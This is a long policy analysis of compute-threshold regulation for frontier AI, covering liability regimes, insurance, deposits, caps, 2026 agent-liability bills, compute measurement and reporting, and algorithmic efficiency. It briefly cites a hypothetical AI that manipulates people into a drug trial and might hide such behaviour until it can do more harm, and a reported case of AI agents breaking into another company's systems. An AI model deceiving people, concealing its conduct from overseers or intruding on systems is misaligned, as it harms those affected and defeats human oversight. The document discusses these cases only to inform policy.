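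The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In a negligence case against an AI developer, a court would likewise examine the developer's precautions but not its decision to train a very large model. Strict liability makes the developer bear the risk of that decision too, so it is more useful for discouraging large runs.

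Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would duplicate insurance that potential victims already have. Those victims would be worse off if the extra safety were worth less than the extra insurance costs. This objection is strongest for ordinary losses, because few people have insurance against a disaster on the scale that a compute threshold is meant to prevent.

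### Disasters larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company therefore treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a run with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion. It would go ahead for a gain of $3 billion, even if the possible harm were $100 trillion.

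The developer also spends too little on safety. Halving the risk would be worth $50 billion to society, but only $0.5 billion to a developer under strict liability. Under negligence, the developer might pay up to $1 billion for the same measure, because taking proper care would free it from liability altogether. Shavell concludes that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care, though less under negligence than under strict liability. But a negligence rule gives a careful developer no reason to cancel the run.

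Limited assets also affect which developers liability deters. In the earlier comparison of fines and taxes, crossing 10^26 FLOP was worth about $2.5 billion to the large developer and $0.3 billion to the smaller one. The table adds invented company values and assumes that crossing creates a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, for which the developer is strictly liable.

| | Company value | Expected loss from liability | Gain from crossing | Decision |
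|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $400 billion | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | Stays below |
| Smaller developer | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion | Crosses |

Like the threat of dissolution, strict liability can restrain a rich company more than a start-up.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. When a smaller accident reveals a risk too large for anyone to insure, courts would award punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The system's makers did not intend this deception, and a more capable system might hide such behaviour until it could do far more damage. A court would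 charge the company for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

The proposal works best if near misses are common. If developers expect 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion disaster, damages of $10 billion per near miss would cover the expected harm. If they expect only ten near misses per disaster, each award would have to be $1 trillion, ten times what the $100 billion developer owns. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then probably fail to prevent the most extreme risks.

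They could still deter some runs. If there are ten near misses for every disaster, a run with a 1% chance of disaster has roughly a 10% chance of a near miss. If courts took everything the developer owned after a near miss, its expected loss would be about $10 billion, compared with $1 billion under ordinary strict liability. The $10 billion is a tenth of the expected harm, but more than three times the private gain. However, courts would have to bankrupt a company over a disaster that had not occurred.

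Current American law does not allow the punitive damages Weil proposes. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not occur, according to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong summary of the proposal. Judges could change these rules, but legislators are more likely to, and a statute would give developers advance notice.

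Weil concedes in the discussion below the summary that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore make the damages depend on whether the best precautions against the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

### Compulsory insurance

Developers have little reason to insure themselves against disasters that would bankrupt them. If the $100 billion developer bought $10 trillion of cover, 99% of its premium would pay for losses it would otherwise never bear. Weil would therefore require insurance by law, and the LessWrong summary extends the requirement to training as well as release. A developer could start a run only after an insurer sold it a policy it could afford.

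This would help most with small developers. If the law required $100 billion of cover and the insurer put the chance of a disaster at 1%, the premium would be at least $1 billion. That is more than three times what the smaller developer in the table would gain by crossing the line, so it would stay below. A company worth $100 billion or more already has that much to lose, so the requirement would hardly change its expected cost.

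Insurance can also make developers less careful. If the insurer cannot see what precautions a developer takes, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same, and a fully insured developer has none of its own money at risk. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $200 million might train its nuclear operators well to protect that money, but neglect their training once it has $1 billion of cover. Insurers of AI developers could check the size of a training run fairly easily, but would find it harder to judge whether engineers took a warning seriously.

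*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests basing premiums on training compute, safety tests and how widely a developer releases its models. A new frontier training run would lead the insurer to reassess the policy. Weil prefers insurers, which lose their own money if they are too lenient, to the licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would choose and pay those assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

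Insurers can also go bankrupt. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that private insurers could not cover a disaster of that size, so their premiums would leave out most of the extreme risk. He argues that better containment and monitoring would reduce both ordinary and extreme risks, but that a premium based only on ordinary risks would still leave large runs too cheap.

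For now, insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but insurers are adding exclusions as losses grow. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. If the law required developers to have insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban training. A developer that would not owe victims compensation has no liability to insure, so insurance also depends on developers being liable for harm, as Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

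### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers, the owners of all licensed reactors contribute. The act also caps the industry's total liability, so victims of a very large accident might not recover everything from the operators.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, which would simplify lawsuits and keep premiums down. The paper argues that a cap need not weaken deterrence if lawmakers set it well above what developers could pay, since bankruptcy limits their liability anyway. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that capping liability, as nuclear law does,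 doesn't limit the harm itself.

Weil thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims. He adds that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody has a reliable method for advanced AI. But he supports sharing the cost of a disaster among developers. Three developers worth $100 billion each could together pay $300 billion, or 3% of a $10 trillion disaster. Sharing would give each developer a reason to watch the others, but it would not raise the price of the developer's own run, because the developer would still risk at most its own $100 billion.

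### Deposits and catastrophe bonds

A government could avoid having to collect from a bankrupt company by taking the money in advance. American coal companies must post a bond before they open a mine, and get it back once they have restored the land. An AI developer could similarly pay a deposit before a large training run and recover it after several years of safe operation.

Suppose the deposit is $10 million for each 10^24 FLOP above 10^26. The developer of the example run would deposit $4 billion. If the government held the money for five years and paid 4% interest while the developer could have earned 8% elsewhere, the deposit would cost the developer about $800 million. A 1% chance of losing the deposit would add only $40 million to the expected cost, and a safety measure that halved that chance would save $20 million. The deposit would therefore work mostly as a tax on the size of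 the run.

The government would also have to decide when a model was safe enough for a refund. Restored land stays visible, but someone could steal a model and misuse it after the developer had its money back. Large deposits would also shut out some useful companies. Shavell (2005) similarly finds that minimum asset requirements reduce excessive risk-taking but exclude some companies that could afford to pay for the average harm they cause.

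*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes selling catastrophe bonds to investors to raise money for damages. The investors' money sits in a separate fund, which is drawn on if a defined disaster happens. Until then, the developer pays them a yearly return, which rises if independent assessors give the developer a poor safety rating. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund a year and demand a return of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could then support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

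At that size, each developer's yearly payment would be 2% of the example run's cost, far too little to deter it. A developer required to raise a $10 billion fund would pay $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, enough to affect its decision. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he could profit from such a market. A reader objected that the worst disasters would leave no courts to order the payout.

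### Aguirre's caps and liability

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, combines liability with a ban. Anthony Aguirre, who works with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP. He would also limit the speed at which a finished system runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. Below these caps, his rules depend on three properties:

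- Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without much human oversight.
- Generality is the ability to do many kinds of work, including work the developer did not train the system for.
- Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in one property | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on its use |
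| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays below a set level, and a permanent kill switch |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, and victims could claim full damages from any company responsible. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence and would face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

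A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or by staying below a compute limit set at no more than a tenth of the caps. The example run is half the training cap but at least five times this limit, so its developer would need one of the other exemptions. The limit creates a notch, because one more operation could expose a developer to strict liability for the whole system. The notch would be larger for rich companies than for start-ups, as in the earlier table.

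Aguirre recommends liability partly because legislators could introduce it quickly, while safety regulation takes years. But he writes that liability "is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" and relies on the caps and regulation for the worst dangers.

### The 2026 bills on AI agents

Congress has focused on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block attempted hacking before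 any damage occurred.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also let people sue over hacking by AI agents, as Crowell & Moring report. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let victims bring product liability claims for a broader range of harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

Under these bills, liability depends on harm or attempted hacking, not on the size of the training run. The developer of a small model that broke into a bank could be liable, while the example run would create no liability if its agents caused no harm and attempted no hacking. The Hawley–Murphy bill also requires fault, so a developer with reasonable safeguards could train a model of any size without being liable. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicted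 that liability would make companies "pay a little bit more attention" to training, but he did not claim that it would make them train smaller models.

### Training or release?

A developer that fears lawsuits can train a model, test it and then decide whether to sell it. As with the risk of a government order to suspend a model, a 20% chance of having to shelve the model after testing would not make the example run unprofitable. Liability that arises only after release will make this developer more careful with the finished model, perhaps limiting who can use it, but will not stop the training run.

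Liability affects the training decision more when a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. If developers had to pay for such attacks, a developer could still be liable for a model it never released to customers. But the developer might respond by isolating its training computers better, which would probably cost less than giving up a $3 billion gain.

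A law meant to discourage large runs themselves would have to impose a cost when training starts. Compulsory insurance could do this if insurers charged more for larger runs and the policy covered internal use. A deposit based on compute would do it more predictably. Strict liability for runs above a threshold could also persuade a rich company to stay below it, if the company believed that a disaster was fairly likely and that courts would still be able to make it pay after one.

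## How would a regulator know that a threshold had been crossed?

Officials would need to know how large a training run was before they could collect a compute tax, check permits, enforce a ban or reclaim a subsidy. A court would need the same figure before holding a developer strictly liable for a run above a threshold. Under current laws, that figure comes mainly from the developer, which knows better than anyone how much compute went into each model.

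Developers have little reason to hide how much compute they used when reporting it costs them little. In the earlier illustration, reporting the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would trigger duties costing about $30 million a year. Reporting the same run would cost $400 million under the flat tax described earlier and $1.6 billion under the rising one. Under a ban, the developer could lose the whole private gain, assumed to be $3 billion, and perhaps the company.

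A government that introduces a charge may lose information it used to get. Officials could collect reports for a few years before charging anyone, then compare later reports with that record of normal practice. This would work less well if developers expected the charge and began to understate the size of their training runs early.

### When a run begins and ends

A charge also needs rules about what to count. The most detailed rules in use are probably the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to tell whether a model has passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Non-binding guidelines may be good enough for a duty to notify, but a developer facing a tax bill of hundreds of millions of dollars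 would have reason to challenge every unclear rule in court.

The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the same developer counts as part of the same model, even after release. Developers should estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, their notice to the Commission must give the figure to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it. If it is below, they must keep tracking the total.

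The rules are less clear about when the count ends. A recital to the Act counts compute that improves a model before deployment, while the guidelines tell developers to monitor compute throughout the model's life. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then spends another 2 × 10^25 teaching it to reason better. Under the flat tax, the developer would owe nothing if the count stopped at release, but $10 million if it continued. A tax law could remove the ambiguity by charging developers each year for any compute they had added.

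### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by an AI model) | Yes |
| Training an older model whose parameters the new one reuses | Yes |
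| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Training a larger model whose answers the new one learns from | No |
| Training separate models that score the new one's answers | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. The exception for public data is practical, since developers often can't tell AI-written text on the internet from the rest. But under a tax, the exception would reward developers for publishing their synthetic data. If 5 × 10^25 FLOP of the example run had gone into generating synthetic data, publishing that data would save $50 million under the flat tax and $375 million under the rising one.

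The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer could report the example run as 3.85 × 10^26 FLOP and stay within that margin. This would cut the flat tax from $400 million to about $285 million and the rising tax from $1.6 billion to about $810 million. The rule asks for the developer's best judgement, so deliberately choosing the low figure would break it, but officials would struggle to prove intent. A tax would need a narrower margin, or a final bill based on records from the finished run.

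### Converting number formats

Computers can store a number in 4, 8, 16 or 32 bits. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and an H100 chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format.

One proposal would instead convert operations into "standard FLOP", counting a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7, an 8-bit one as 1 and a 16-bit one as 1.2. The table applies both methods to the example run, treating all its operations as multiplications in a single format.

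| Format | Flat tax with equal counting | Flat tax with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | $400 million | $250 million |
| 8-bit | $400 million | $400 million |
| 16-bit | $400 million | $500 million |

Counting operations equally in every format is simpler, but it encourages developers to use longer formats, because each taxed operation then does more useful work. Weighting operations by how much a model learns from them in each format could remove that distortion. The proposal recommends basing the weights on experiments that compare training runs differing only in format. Officials would have to repeat the experiments as formats and training methods changed.

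### Adding related runs together

Under the European Commission's rules, a developer that builds on its own older model has to include the older model's compute. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example run, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a second company could add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than California's entire threshold, without becoming the model's provider. The one-third rule spares companies that make small changes, but a tax would also need a fixed upper limit on added compute.

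The proposal for standard FLOP has a much stricter aggregation rule. It would count every computation in a model's history back to September 2021, including the training of any model that generated some of its data, and of any model that helped to train that one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, uses 5 × 10^24 more to generate training data with it for a smaller model, and then trains the smaller model with 9 × 10^25. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total is 9.5 × 10^25, just below 10^26. Under the stricter rule, it is 3.95 × 10^26, and the flat tax on it is $295 million.

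The stricter rule would stop developers from moving a large model's abilities into a model whose own training compute was small. But if the large model generated training data for ten others, its training compute would count ten more times, once for each. That might suit a ban meant to limit the abilities any model can inherit. A tax would need to credit what the developer had already paid on the large model.

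Record-keeping would be even harder. The proposal exempts models from tracing if they start from random numbers and data that provably existed before September 2021. But nearly every commercial model also learns from newer text, some of it written by other AI systems, and nobody can trace all of it. A workable rule would probably trace private data and reused parameters but leave out public text, as the Commission does.

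### What Danish taxpayers hid

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who lose money by reporting honestly. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how often such people cheat, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and, the following year, sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

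The results depended on whether anyone besides the taxpayer reported the income. Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the authorities, which is called third-party reporting. An earlier working paper on the experiment put evasion at 0.3% of income reported by third parties, compared with 37% of income reported only by the taxpayer. Since third parties reported about 95% of all income, total evasion was around 2%.

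These rates count only the evasion that auditors found, so the true rate for self-reported income is probably higher than 37%. The gap between the rates is too large to be explained by Danish honesty. Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates increased evasion of self-reported income only a little. Audits and warning letters led people to declare more self-reported income but did not change how much they declared of the income that third parties had already reported.

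For a compute tax, this evidence suggests that a second source of information about a developer's computing would matter more than a low tax rate, and that inspectors should go mainly to developers whose computing nobody else reports. The evidence may not carry over fully, because a Danish wage earner could gain a few thousand kroner by cheating, while an AI developer could gain hundreds of millions of dollars and has lawyers and engineers to help.

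### Cloud companies as third parties

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer is in a similar position to an employer that pays wages. Its bill shows how many chips the customer used and for how long. The Commission's guidelines give a formula that turns those records into training compute:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × top speed × share of top speed achieved.

The bill covers only the first three terms, and the top speed depends on the number format. A bill for 246 million H100-hours, the amount that Grok 4 used, would correspond to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of their top speed in a 16-bit format. At 60% of top speed in an 8-bit format, it would correspond to about 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP, four times as much. The flat tax would be $163 million in the first case and about $950 million in the second. A regulator could therefore use a bill to tell that a developer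 has probably crossed a threshold, but not to calculate the tax owed.

Officials could still use the bill to check a developer's report. If the developer claimed to have trained one model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP on those chips, that would imply the chips ran at only about 10% of their top 16-bit speed, while the Commission's worked examples assume 50%. The developer might answer that it used most of the hours for experiments or for serving customers, so it would need to keep separate records for each job.

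Third-party reporting fails if both parties agree to lie. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, explain that large firms with accurate accounts can rarely keep such a lie secret, because any one of their many employees may reveal it. Large cloud companies fit that description. But some also own shares in the developers they serve, as Amazon does in Anthropic, and so stand to gain if a developer avoids a charge. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would make collusion riskier for both companies.

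Developers that own their data centres don't rent from a company that could report on them, much as self-employed people have no employer to report their income. Chip makers, electricity suppliers and construction firms could provide some of the missing information.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stronger role for cloud companies. A developer would notify its government before a large run, and the cloud company would check that notification before granting access to the chips. This check suits a ban better than reporting after the fact does, because officials could stop a run before it produced a model.

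### Chips, power and meters

Other records could fill some of the gaps:

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who first bought the chips | Resale, smuggling and use | Sellers have them |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip now | What the chips are doing | Proposed |
| Electricity records | How much power a site draws | Whether it is training models or serving customers | Suppliers have them |
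| Inspections | Logs, code and answers from staff | Work done at sites the inspectors don't know about | Possible now, with access |
| Added power and network meters | How chips use energy and exchange data over time | What they are calculating | Partly developed |
| Metering built into chips | How much training took place, and perhaps what kind | Whether someone has tampered with the meter | Research |

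A chip registry would be most useful for ruling out companies that have too few chips to cross a threshold. The example run needs the equivalent of about 28,000 H100 chips working for a year, so a company with 2,000 could not have done it in that time unless it also rented chips or held some that the registry missed. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry among their proposals but warn that these proposals vary widely in how ready they are. Smuggling would leave gaps in the registry, as the earlier estimates for China show.

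Electricity use gives a similar upper limit. A site drawing 25 megawatts, the level at which Senator Warner's bill would require electricity reports, could power about 18,000 H100s and would need about 19 months to complete the example run. A smaller site would take longer, so the reports would cover most single sites capable of such a run, but officials would still need to find out what the electricity was used for.

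*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could also undermine registration rules based on site size by spreading training over many sites.

A regulator could learn more from meters on the chips themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated versions to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's chips. Experts disagree about whether they can work between rival governments. The most optimistic estimate is that they could reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic is that it's impossible. A government that wanted to impose a charge in 2027 would have to rely on accounts, inspectors and witnesses.

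### The American reporting rules

The national reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 lapsed in January 2025. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed turning it into a regular system. Companies would have reported to the department every quarter on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and very large computing clusters, both current ones and those planned for the next six months.

In January 2024 the department had also proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered American customers, so it would not have provided reports from cloud companies on OpenAI or Anthropic. Part of the proposal was based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so revoking Biden's order did not remove the proposal's whole legal basis.

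Neither rule appears to be final. California's vetoed SB 1047 was broader and would have required cluster operators to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model. The FRONTIER Act, the EU's rules and the state laws now in force all rely on reports from developers.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips but would not show how large a model somebody had trained on them.

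### The price of a false report

If a developer that lied about a run only had to pay the tax it originally owed, lying would cost it nothing. It would either escape the tax or pay it late. The law therefore has to add a penalty. By Becker's reasoning, that penalty has to satisfy

extra penalty > charge avoided × (1 − chance of discovery) / chance of discovery.

The table gives the smallest penalty that would make honesty the cheaper choice for a developer that hid the example run completely.

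| Chance of discovery | Extra penalty under the flat tax | Extra penalty under the rising tax |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $44 million | $178 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | $3.6 billion | $14.4 billion |

A developer caught evading the tax must always pay more in total, including the tax itself, than the charge it tried to avoid. Today's fines would be far too small. If a government introduced the flat tax but kept a $1 million fine for a false report, a developer could expect to save money by lying unless the chance of being caught was above 99.7%. Reports from cloud companies would raise that chance.

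The law should treat honest mistakes more leniently, or developers would waste effort defending every estimate. It could charge interest on an underpayment within the permitted margin and save the large penalty for deliberate or reckless falsehoods. Developers that corrected a report before an investigation could also pay less.

This approach works less well under a ban, because a company that already faces dissolution for an illegal run has no reason to confess to it. The Sanders–Casar bill would have this problem unless individual executives feared a longer sentence for lying. Enforcement would depend heavily on checks before training and on employees willing to report violations.

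### Trade secrets and surveillance

Developers also have legitimate reasons to resist disclosure. Competitors can use the size of a run to infer how much a developer is spending and which methods it thinks will work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. A government could keep the reports confidential, as it does with tax returns, and publish only totals. But with so few leading developers, totals can still reveal a single company's compute. If the government published the combined compute of two companies, each could subtract its own and learn the other's.

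Confidential computing, which recent chips support, could reduce how much inspectors need to see. It lets a developer and an evaluator run agreed code on private material and learn only the result, so the evaluator could test a model without getting a copy of its parameters. The Board thinks this protection probably would not withstand every attack by a government, so developers might still refuse to use it for their most valuable models.

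Officials could also use cloud reports on large training runs to monitor ordinary customers. Sastry and colleagues name personal privacy and the concentration of power among the risks, and recommend excluding small-scale computing. A law could require reports only on customers that rent more than 10 million H100-hours in a year (about $20 million). Even at full speed in an 8-bit format, that many hours produce only about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so no customer below the limit could pass 10^26 FLOP in a year with one provider. To catch customers that divide a run among several providers, officials would need a lower limit, which would bring more hospitals, universities and film studios into the reports.

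## Would developers reach the same capability with less training compute?

Even a regulator that measured the compute used in every training run exactly would not know what the resulting models can do. If a charge raises the price of compute, developers will look for other ways to build equally capable models, just as the drug company in the tax example moved its screening from computers to the laboratory. The harm that worries regulators comes from what a model can do, not from computing itself, so a developer that builds the same model with less compute avoids the charge without reducing the danger.

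Suppose a developer could match the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with only 10^26 by spending more on data and researchers. Without a tax, the switch would save $400 million in computing, so the developer would make it only if the extra data and research cost less than that. The flat tax described earlier adds $400 million to the saving, so the developer would spend up to $800 million on the extra data and research. Under the rising tax, it would spend up to $2 billion. Under either tax, the developer would reach the same capability at a higher cost.

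### How fast the required compute falls

Even without a tax, developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, because their methods and data improve. Research led by Anson Ho in 2024 found that the compute needed for pre-training fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, including a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year.

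A later estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of a developer's methods. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The answer depends heavily on k. One Llama family gives a central estimate of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

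MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a slightly different measure, the yearly fall in the least compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For each level, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold in a weighted average. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

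Few developers publish their compute, so one odd pair of models can distort estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 244 million. The article calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of about a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times.

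The table shows what four of these rates would do to a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Compute needed after one year to match a 10^26 FLOP model | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a developer could match the example run without crossing the threshold after about 18 months, or after about 11 months if it falls 6-fold a year. President Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP at that time would need about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10^23 at the faster one.

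Which rate matters depends on the purpose of the charge. If a government wants to keep a known dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, it should focus on the model that has that ability and took the least compute to train, which is what MIRI's author measured. If it wants to slow the most advanced developers, the estimate by Ho and colleagues is more relevant.

### Would a limit on compute slow better methods too?

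Past efficiency gains came while training runs were growing quickly, and they may partly depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, a better balance between model size and data and the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, a factor of 100,000 lower.

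Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful that a cap would help. He estimated the compute that researchers had used to develop 36 improvements found in two recent models. Half of the improvements would have been possible even if nobody had been able to use more than eight H100 chips. But a University of Chicago team reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Both findings can be true if there are many small improvements that need little compute and a few big ones that need a lot. In that case, counting improvements, as Barnett does, understates the effect of a cap.

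A cap could delay progress even if methods kept improving at the same rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year. A gain of 0.55 units would then take nearly two years instead of one, though it could take anywhere from about one year to more than five.

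### Thinking longer before answering

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question. OpenAI trained its o1 model, released in 2024, to reason through a problem before replying, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that an OpenAI researcher compared this improvement to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates a much smaller gain for early reasoning models, roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics.

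The extra computing costs money every time someone uses the model. Suppose a developer saves $800 million by training with 10^26 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26, then spends one cent more on each answer. A service that gives 2 billion answers a day would use up the saving in 40 days. A research team that asked 5 million hard questions could spend an extra $10 on each and still save $750 million. A training tax is therefore easiest to avoid for developers that use their models internally and for anyone who needs only a few very good answers.

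Governments could also tax the compute used to generate answers, but Mowshowitz warned that this would push developers back towards larger training runs. Scarcity does not seem to have caused the switch to reasoning models, since no government was charging OpenAI for training compute.

### Learning from larger models and better data

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method loosely called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The method works less well for smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range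 of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten.

Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, weakens a tax more than a cap. If one developer pays the tax and trains a very large model, others can distill it and stay below the tax threshold. Under a cap that binds everyone, nobody can train that larger model, so distillation lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute but does not extend them. Small developers can also start from a model whose parameters someone else has published. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best such models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

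Better data may matter more than any of these methods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year implies that the later model used compute a million times more efficiently. Epoch AI doubts that design changes could explain so large a gain, and suspects that most of it came from cleaner text, synthetic data and material chosen for the tasks developers care about. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn by trial and error. They have also been buying more chips, so a compute shortage is not needed to explain this spending. A compute tax would give developers another reason to move money into data, and a compute cap would not limit spending on data.

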